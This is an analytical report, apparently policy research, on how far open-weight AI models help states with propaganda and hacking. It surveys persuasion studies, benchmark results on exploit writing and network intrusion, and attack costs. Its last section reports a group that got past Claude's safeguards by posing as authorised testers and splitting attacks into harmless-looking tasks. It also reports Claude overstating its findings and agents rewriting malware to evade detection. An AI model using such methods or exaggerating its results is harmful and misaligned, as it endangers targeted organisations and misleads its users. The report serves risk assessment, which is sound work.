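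Larger models were more persuasive, but the returns shrank quickly. Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters added about 2.9 points, half the average effect. The better small models were more persuasive than this trend predicted. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, two open-weight models small enough to run on a gaming computer, were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the best hosted models of the time. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than messages written by people.

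Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why larger models were more persuasive. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Once they adjusted for that score, a model's size no longer predicted how persuasive it was. The larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because the small ones sometimes wrote nonsense, and the best hosted models already had perfect scores. This analysis was not part of the registered plan, but it fits Musser's model well, since it suggests that a better model mostly gives a propagandist a higher p.

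Other comparisons have generally had similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between models and people (a standardised difference of 0.02, where researchers usually call 0.2 small). In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters were among the most persuasive, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The "voter" in that test was another language model, so the result is weak evidence of how well these models persuade people.

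### A Russian site before and after AI

Experiments don't show whether real propagandists gain anything. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a real case that allows an unusually clear before-and-after comparison. DC Weekly, part of a Russian operation, posed as an American news site with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. From 20 September it used a hosted OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is clear because the site accidentally published some of the model's notes to its operators, including one about taking a cynical tone on NATO.

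Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period and covered a wider range of topics. They then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets persuaded people. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases.

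This is good evidence that AI helped the site grow without putting readers off, but weaker evidence about wages, because the operators had previously been copying and pasting, which is even cheaper than using a language model. AI let them rewrite articles from outlets that didn't share their politics, with the slant they wanted and in words that a search engine couldn't trace to the source. Other things may have changed at the same time. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and the Hamas attack on Israel, less than three weeks after it, probably affected the choice of topics.

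DC Weekly did all this with a hosted model that was already well behind the frontier. The wider network, CopyCop, later switched to running its own models.

### Accounts, distribution and audience

Writing is only part of the cost of propaganda. The Internet Research Agency had about 600 employees in 2014 and an estimated budget of $10 million, about half of it apparently for salaries, according to press reports that Musser cites. If every employee had been a writer and a model had saved two-thirds of their pay, the total budget would have fallen by a third. Using the proportions in the illustration, replacing a model that is right 75% of the time with a flawless one would have saved about another 3%. These savings are overestimates, since some staff must have managed people, run accounts or fixed computers.

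Most platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and underground sellers offer access to numbers that can receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. One verification cost $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and identity rules are strict. Verifying ten thousand American accounts would therefore cost $2,600. Fake comments cost about €10 for 200, or €0.05 each, which is less than Musser's average for a Russian writer.

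A newly verified fake account has no followers or history, and the platform may remove it the next day. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, one large supplier's phone numbers worked only 21% of the time, though another's worked more than 90% of the time. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than writing for it. Language models from 2023 do little to reduce that cost, and newer models don't help much either if they only write text.

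Campaigns also have to pay to get people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought $199.74 of advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a political chatbot. They got 55 conversations, at a total cost of $3.68 each. The model accounted for five cents of that, or a little over 1%, so getting a better model for free would have barely reduced the campaign's cost.

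The researchers also estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for video advertisements. That comparison is shaky because it assumes that conversations work as well in real life as in an experiment, while advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect. The median expert in the researchers' own survey expected advertisements to keep 14%, which would lower their cost to about $7 per voter. The five-cent figure is much more reliable because it comes from a bill.

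Many campaigns that used AI seem to have reached few people. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models, and judged that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but it also had access to the usage logs. The Internet Research Agency had no such models, but Facebook estimated that its posts may have been shown to as many as 126 million users. Even campaigns that reach a large audience may not change people's minds. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* cites research that found that most exposure to such material reinforces what voters already believe.

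Critics reasonably reply that reach is a poor measure of harm. DC Weekly helped spread a false story that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and so did members of the US Congress, who were voting on aid to Ukraine. The thousands of rewritten articles around it probably had few devoted readers, but they made the site look like a newspaper. Some campaigns don't need to persuade anyone because they only try to bury a subject in noise. In interviews for *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), people who counter propaganda in Taiwan described outright deception as one part of a wider effort to make certain opinions look more common than they are. The public record also leaves out campaigns that nobody has caught.

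This is a reason to take cheap propaganda seriously, but it doesn't make the next model more important. A 2023 model can already write filler for a website, or text for a campaign meant to create noise, where the writing can be even worse.

A state can also run such models on modest hardware. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated how much computing power past disinformation campaigns, including one around the Brexit referendum, would have needed if they had used open models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, an old type that sells second-hand on eBay, would have been more than enough for any of them. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size can do the campaigns' work, but the experiments above come close to showing it for short political messages.

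A near-frontier release adds very little to a state actor's ability to produce ordinary written propaganda in English. The substitutes view is right about this task, although the substitute is an earlier open-weight model.

### Conversations

Dialogue is the best candidate for an exception. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

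Here too, size mattered less than later training. The researchers estimated that ten times as much training computation added 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make a small open-weight model more persuasive. At each turn, Llama 3.1-8B wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, called a reward model, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and get around the safeguards on the largest models.

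But that result depended on a large hosted model. The reward model that selected the small open model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. A state that wanted to work in private would have to build its reward model from open weights, which is probably feasible, though this experiment didn't test it. It would also need tens of thousands of conversations with real people and a record of how each one changed their opinions. An intelligence service could pay for that, but a small contractor might struggle to.

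More recent work suggests that hosted models have become more persuasive. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were only about as persuasive as political videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. All seven models in that study were hosted. On average, conversations with four models from 2025 raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state fees at state colleges by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the newer chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 in the earlier study, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better arguments.

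Length is very important. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set hosted models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI won by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

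A fake persona on a messaging app has to keep to roughly those limits, because a real person can't type 294 words in a second. A covert operation would therefore lose much of what makes the newest models exceptional. It would still have a model as persuasive as a champion debater for a few cents a conversation, and no propaganda office could hire thousands of champion debaters. The experiment doesn't show whether an older open-weight model would do as well under the same limits.

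The operation also has to get people to talk to its chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service on DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 5, a hosted one. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For some voters, the chatbot quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

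After five weeks, only a third of those users had seen the subject mentioned, and the researchers had to add economic news and suggested topics to raise that figure to 60%. The full eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open attempt to persuade people, in a survey at the end, moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, these effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

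This is the most realistic test so far, and it suggests that hidden persuasion through chatbots is not very effective. The result applies most directly to a government that controls a popular chatbot. It applies less to fake accounts on social media, which can join arguments that people are already having. Still, most of the large effects in this literature come from studies that paid people to take part in a political conversation, and no state can arrange that for a whole electorate.

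### Agents, video and small languages

Agents could matter more than any improvement in writing because they might maintain accounts, a job older models left to people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of agents that infiltrate online communities and make an opinion look more widely shared than it is. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) ranks such systems on four levels. At the third, agents watch how people respond, change their messages or targets, and coordinate several accounts with little supervision. At the fourth, they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates whole campaigns, predicts a shift from occasional bursts of propaganda to accounts that act like ordinary users for months.

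These works are mostly arguments and simulations, and none measures a swarm's effects on real people. Crude swarms already exist, though, and the University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that even small models could keep a fake account's personality consistent, though so consistent that it might help platforms detect the account.

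A near-frontier model would probably run fake accounts better than an older one, with fewer mistakes and less supervision. But mistakes do the operator less harm in disinformation than in hacking. A fake account that says something odd may lose a few followers or, at worst, be banned, and the operator has hundreds more. It is therefore plausible that disinformation is an exception. Someone could test this by having old and new open-weight models run accounts on a simulated platform and counting the hours of human help each needs.

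Video depends on different models, so a state that downloads a better language model gets better scripts but no more convincing pictures. The little evidence there is suggests that old tools already fool people. Puri cites experiments in which people recognised fake faces and cloned voices made by tiny models only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. These were still images and audio clips, however, and good fake video is much harder to make. Musser points out that Russia made little use of faked video for years after the technology appeared, and suspects that propagandists adopt tools when they become easy to use, more than when they become powerful. If so, a simple free app could matter more than the release of a more powerful model.

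Languages with few speakers are the exception that follows most directly from the cost formula. All the experiments on readers described here used English. If an old model writes broken Amharic and only 15% of its drafts are usable, it saves nothing in the illustration above, because a person can write the posts more cheaply. A new model with 75% usable drafts would save $1.47 a post, nearly the maximum. The same release could be worth a good deal to a Russian office that targets Ethiopia but almost nothing to one that writes in English.

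Nobody seems to have measured these shares for small languages. In interviews with practitioners in Taiwan and India, Daepp and colleagues found that AI's practical benefits included working across languages and media and avoiding detection. DC Weekly used AI to turn Russian state news into English. Rather than wait for a new release, a state could train an older open-weight model further on local newspapers, much as Singapore did for Southeast Asian languages, if enough text exists and the state has someone who can read the results.

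## How far open models lower the cost of cyber operations

Hackers depend on recent models far more than propagandists do. Open-weight models from the second half of 2026 can write exploits for current software and take over small simulated networks without human help. As far as public tests show, no open-weight model could do either in 2025. Each success costs between $40 and $1,000 in computing. What a state gains depends on which part of an attack it needs help with and whether it already employs people who can do that part.

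### The stages of an attack and the tests that cover them

An attack on a computer network has roughly four stages. The attacker finds a flaw in software that the target uses, then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of a computer. From there the attacker moves through the network to what it wants, such as files or the main servers. It must stay hidden throughout, for an hour if it is stealing money and perhaps for years if it is spying. Many attackers skip the first two stages by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

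| Stage | Main public tests | What the tests supply or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | CyberGym | The model gets a description of the flaw |
| Writing an exploit | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | The model gets the flaw itself |
| Moving through a network | AISI's cyber ranges, Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Nobody defends AISI's networks, and most contain a planted route |
| Staying hidden | Hardly any | Setting off an alarm costs the model nothing |

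A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which researchers test attacks. These tests cover the middle of an operation best and the end, when the attacker tries to stay hidden, worst. This limits what they show about spy services, which need to stay hidden more than almost any other attacker.

### Finding flaws

Older models are already good at finding software flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February 2026, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser over two weeks, 14 of which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated as high-severity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos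 Preview's abilities. AISLE's claim is weaker evidence than the Firefox result, because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

The newest models help mainly by giving users fewer false alarms to investigate. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because Mythos Preview is so good at exploiting flaws, since a model can check whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it. Even so, when Mythos Preview searched curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, it reported one minor flaw and four false alarms.

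GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of the hosted models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

Some of this skill may come from memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had drawn on code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this as well. Such memory might help a state attack widely used open-source software, but it would not help against a program that a foreign ministry had written for itself.

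### Writing exploits

The newest models have pulled ahead in developing exploits. ExploitBench, which is built on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, divides an exploit into 16 capabilities, the last of which is running any code the attacker likes. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview got that far on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model tested reached that point in the standard set-up, though one did so twice with proprietary agent software.

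ExploitGym covers 898 software flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many of the world's servers. With two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of them and Opus 4.6 for 15. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only about two months before it announced Mythos Preview. An open-weight model only a few months behind the best models can therefore lack most of an ability if the best models have just improved sharply.

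Kimi K3 was in that position in July 2026. In the joint British and American test mentioned earlier, the best closed models ran code of their choosing on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 did so on none. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 made partial progress, scoring 32% overall, somewhat above GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

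The Decoder suggests that this gap may come from distillation, because Anthropic's filters would have left Moonshot few answers about advanced hacking to copy. Nobody has shown this, and it can't fully explain how Chinese models perform in general, because GLM-5.3 did far better a few weeks later.

GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78.0%, according to Z.ai figures reported by eWeek. With six hours per flaw on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 wrote 130 exploits and Mythos 5 wrote 247. With two hours per flaw, GLM-5.3 wrote 105, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. That is seven times as many as Opus 4.6 and about two-thirds as many as Mythos Preview. That comparison is rough because Z.ai used a slightly smaller set of 869 flaws.

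These scores suggest that GLM-5.3 has the same kind of exploit ability as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often, contrary to a claim that began to circulate in September that it matches Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues claimed only that the two have the same kind of ability, and the CAISI assessment of 17 September that they cite called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Neither statement implies that the two models are equally good.

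A model that succeeds less often can still succeed often enough to be useful. Firefox is open-source, so a security fix can appear in its public code before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI started from such fixes when it used GLM-5.3 to build an attack on Firefox. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the model produced working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. These exploits are the best evidence so far that a downloadable model can do valuable offensive work, because the target was real software in use at the time.

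Anthropic had found the same with its own models. Mythos Preview built exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and complete attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, where the source code isn't public and the attacker has to reconstruct what changed. Historically, a shortage of experts limited the work of turning fixes into exploits more than any other step. A service with GLM-5.3 can now try it on every fix that Mozilla publishes, for less than most experts charge for a few days' work.

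### Moving through a network

AISI's July 2026 study, the most careful comparison of open and closed models on whole attacks, also tests single skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites. It rates 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years in the field.

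At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

AISI tested whole attacks on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model for hacking even when it came out.

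AISI uses these two sets of results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models it tested in 2025. It treats the cyber ranges as the weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long task.

Later models went further:

| Range | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
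| The Last Ones, July 2026 | Kimi K3: step 17 of 32 on average, 1 of 10 attempts completed | Best US models: step 28.5 on average, with the top two completing 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 completed | Claude Mythos 5: 2 of 10 completed |
| Doing Life Advanced, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 of 10 completed | Claude Mythos 5: none completed |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: none completed | Claude Mythos 5: none completed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every finished run |

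The December ranges are harder than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) explains that in Doing Life, every machine runs antivirus software and AISI has switched off the weaker ways of logging in. The model starts inside the network and has 23 steps to complete. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords, and its only way in is a website with a known weakness.

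Zero Energy has no planted route in. Security reviewers had checked it and knew of no way in, but the two OpenAI models found one. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed to find one in 12 attempts.

Irregular found a similar pattern in its tests of long attacks. At the end of 2025, every model with public results scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the benchmark's scenarios, and Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 later solved 3 of 13 at least once. Irregular thinks open models trail less in security knowledge than in how reliably they sustain a long operation.

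### How the results fit together

These findings look contradictory. One open-weight model was far behind the best American models in July, another had the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview in September, and a third matched Mythos 5 in December.

Most of the contradiction comes from the choice of comparison model. The July test compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models of the same month, while the December test compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a model from June. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also far behind the best closed models of December, because GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a network that it couldn't. Kimi K3 would have done reasonably well if it too had been compared with a model about six months old. This reading fits AISI's estimate that the lag has broadly held and the 6-to-7-month lag on Epoch AI's cyber index.

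The tests also measure different skills. AISI's December test didn't cover exploit writing, and Moonshot says it cut hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). So Kimi K3.1 Pro may well be worse than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits but better at operating inside a network. According to KrASIA, Z.ai itself says GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at deep exploitation or complete operations.

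GLM-5.3 solved 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, or 23%. This figure is not directly comparable to the 36.7% that Epoch AI lists for Mythos 5, which is the share of all runs that succeeded. If GLM-5.3 made the same number of attempts at each scenario, its share of successful runs would be below 23% unless it succeeded on every attempt at the three it solved.

The small samples make all of these results more uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so they are not enough to conclude that Kimi K3.1 Pro is *better* than Mythos 5.

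### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges have no human defenders, so a model can set off alarms without consequence. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one success that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone gives it a way in. Martin quotes a similar warning from AISI about the December results, which don't necessarily show that either model could get into a well-defended network. The antivirus software in Doing Life adds some realism, but it doesn't ask staff about unusual activity, such as a server copying files at night, as a human defender could.

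Most of the ranges also give the attacker an initial foothold, which real attackers have to gain themselves. The one range that tested this step gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a vulnerable website to target. FrontierCyber, a harder set of tasks from Irregular, has models look for flaws in real targets. Kimi K3 made progress on some of these tasks, but Irregular could not verify any successes.

These omissions make the models look more dangerous than they are, while light elicitation makes them look less dangerous. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models in July and says that it probably slightly underestimated them. The underestimate may be more than slight when the user is a state. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its sudden success in finding flaws to better models and to much better techniques for steering many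 of them at once and filtering the results, and a state service can develop such techniques as well as Mozilla can.

A state with an open model's weights can also train the model further, as Z.ai did to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. Axios reports that the company had the model practise hacking in controlled environments, while KrASIA reports that the hacking skills emerged from longer and more varied training in software development. Either way, somebody with GLM-5.2's weights, enough chips and a good set of practice tasks could in principle have done the same in private. That would take a team nearly as capable as a leading AI company's, so it is a serious possibility for China and less so for Iran.

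A public score therefore overestimates what a model can do alone against an alert opponent and underestimates what a good team could do with it. These errors don't cancel out, because the first applies to states that would rely on the model alone and the second to states that have good teams.

### What an attack costs

In AISI's July study, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The study also compared pairs of models on narrow tasks that both models always solved. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while in the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

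The low prices are weaker evidence of cheap cyber operations than they seem. DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 attack failed after the first few steps of a break-in, which are of little use to an intelligence service. The figures are also the developers' own prices for hosted access, which isn't private.

The eight-chip server that GLM-5.2 needs rents for about $22 an hour at the price used earlier. To match $46 a run, it would have to process 100 million tokens in about two hours. It may be slower, which would make each run cost more, but even three times the cost would matter little to an intelligence service.

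AISI gives a cost per success of about $42 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which covers only the attempt that worked. If failed attempts cost the same and three in ten attempts succeed, each captured network costs about $140. On the advanced range, where one attempt in ten succeeded, it would cost $420. Failures might cost more, since a stuck model can keep trying until it uses up its budget of 200 million tokens.

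An expert who needed 20 hours for such a network and earned $50 an hour would cost $1,000. The 20 hours are AISI's estimate for The Last Ones, and the wage is only an illustration. Using the model instead would save a few hundred dollars per network, which is too little to affect a state's decision to attack a foreign ministry. The saving matters only when a state wants to attack many networks or can't find an expert at any wage.

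### A skilled service

Russia's intelligence services already have exploits, staff and ways into networks, so the clearest gain for them is scale. Suppose a service wants to attack 10,000 small companies once each, and their networks resemble Doing Life. If each attempt cost $42 and 30% succeeded, the service would capture 3,000 networks for $420,000. If people did the work at 20 hours per network, capturing that many would take 60,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of one person's work. The true success rate would be lower, perhaps much lower, because real companies' networks don't have an attack route planted in them.

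The other 7,000 attempts would fail, and some would set off alarms. A criminal gang might not care, but a spy service would, because defenders who catch a new technique at one company can warn all the others. In the uplift formula, scale raises both the value of the result and the expected harm from exposure. A cautious service might therefore use the model only for the dull parts of an operation, such as sorting through what it has found, and leave each decision to a person.

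Open weights probably help a skilled state most with writing exploits. Failed attempts do little harm there, because an intelligence service can test on its own copy of Firefox as often as it needs to. The service also has good reason to avoid a hosted model, because the provider would see which flaw it was working on.

Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. Skilled intelligence services could always turn a published fix into an exploit, but they couldn't do it for every fix within days. An exploit is worth little once its targets have installed the fix, so working faster makes some attacks possible that weren't before.

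There is some evidence that the best models can do things experts can't, or at least don't. Seunghyun Lee, who co-created ExploitBench, had discussed a plan for an exploit with another specialist, but they dropped it as too complicated. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview carried out the plan and produced an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones were unreliable. That reliability is valuable to a state that may get only one chance at a target. But Mythos Preview is closed, and no published result shows an open-weight model doing anything comparable.

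Skilled services can also lose from better models. They keep stocks of flaws that nobody else knows about, and a flaw loses much of its value once the developer fixes it. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations made public after Mythos Preview came out. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Some of those flaws were presumably already in somebody's stock. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the balance between attack and defence isn't settled in advance and will differ from tool to tool, and so far that looks right. However, closed models did most of this repair work, so it is only weak evidence that *open* release hurts attackers.

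North Korea is a special case because its hackers are skilled, mostly want money, and don't seem to mind being identified. Much of the cryptocurrency they might steal sits in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out funds automatically. In simulation, Mythos Preview found a way to steal from all 12 real contracts it was given, which thieves had exploited in 2026. It took a total of $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best Claude model. Even a somewhat weaker open-weight model could be worth a lot to a thief who can first test the theft on a private copy of the contract and needs to succeed only once.

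### A weaker service

Kimi K3.1 Pro completed whole attacks with no expert guiding it, so in principle it gives a government with few experienced hackers an ability it lacked altogether. The likely targets also fit the tests fairly well. A small newspaper in exile or an opposition party's office is much more like Doing Life than Zero Energy, and probably has nobody watching the network at night.

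Even so, someone has to set up the agent and its tools, choose the target, notice when the model is going wrong and interpret its results. AISI's staff and Epoch AI's researchers know how to do this, and the $1,000 cost of a Firefox exploit probably excludes their time. None of these tests put a novice in charge, so nobody knows how well the models would perform with one. A trial in which people with modest technical skills attacked a range with and without an open-weight model would help a great deal, especially if it compared a model from 2026 with one from 2025.

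How much an open-weight model helps also depends on the alternatives. A weaker intelligence service can already buy spyware or hire a contractor, as Ethiopia did, and a vendor's product comes with customer support. An open-weight model is cheaper and leaves no supplier who might be sanctioned or talk to journalists, but it is much less dependable. For now, contractors may be the most likely to benefit, because they have some skill, too few staff and several governments as customers.

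A weaker service has so far gained almost nothing from open models against well-defended targets. It had no realistic chance of breaking into a foreign defence ministry before, and a model that fails on Zero Energy doesn't change that.

### Whether an older model is enough

An open-weight model from 2023 is nearly as useful as a new one for writing propaganda in English. In hacking, this is true only for finding flaws, and even then the older model wastes more of its users' time. For writing exploits and carrying out whole attacks, the models of 2025 were close to useless without an expert, and the difference between GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August was large.

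The two jobs differ in how well they tolerate errors, which explains much of this. A propaganda office can discard bad drafts, so a model that is right three times out of four gives it most of the possible saving. If a single failure ended a ten-step attack, a model that got each step right three times out of four would complete the attack only about 6% of the time. Models can often go back and try another approach, so the real figure would be higher.

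A hacker also faces defenders whose tools improve. Software changes whenever someone finds and fixes a flaw, whereas readers in 2026 are about as easy to persuade as readers in 2023. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models reached the public. By the time a state downloads a comparable model, many of the flaws it could have found are gone, at least from systems whose owners install updates promptly.

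So a lag of 4 to 7 months behind the frontier hurts a hacking service more than a propaganda office, and the hacking service gains more from each new open-weight release. How much it gains depends on the target. A state needs a model close to the frontier to attack an organisation that updates its software within days. If the organisation hasn't updated for months, older exploits still work and the state may not need a model at all.

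## Which models state-linked groups use, and what providers can stop

The substitutes view predicts that state-linked groups will keep using hosted models, while the access view predicts that they will move to models they can run themselves. Groups have done both. In 2026, a Russian espionage group ran much of its work through Claude. A Russian propaganda network had already moved to its own copies of Llama by then.

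### Espionage on hosted models

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent, and spent ten days investigating. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company and were running authorised tests, and they split the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

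Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and told the authorities. Nobody outside the group knows how much the ban disrupted its work. But the group's choice of model is evidence against the access view. This Chinese state group could have downloaded DeepSeek or Qwen, but it used an American service that could log every request. Either it thought Claude was better by enough to justify the risk, or it didn't expect anyone to review its requests.

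The Russian case is stronger evidence because the group is one of the most careful in the world. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It links one group, GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-component makers, stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, and took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

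AI agents did much of the routine work. They registered web addresses, sent phishing emails, sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. If a product had, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected again. The human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

Anthropic says it disrupted the operation, but by then the group had obtained most of the items on this list. The company found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. Everyone else in the report, including the Russians, had used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. So a top espionage service accepted the exposure that comes with using a hosted model, even though the model was below the frontier. Perhaps it had tried open-weight models and found them worse at long tasks. GLM-5.3, the first open-weight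 model to write exploits well, came out only at the end of August, after the period covered.

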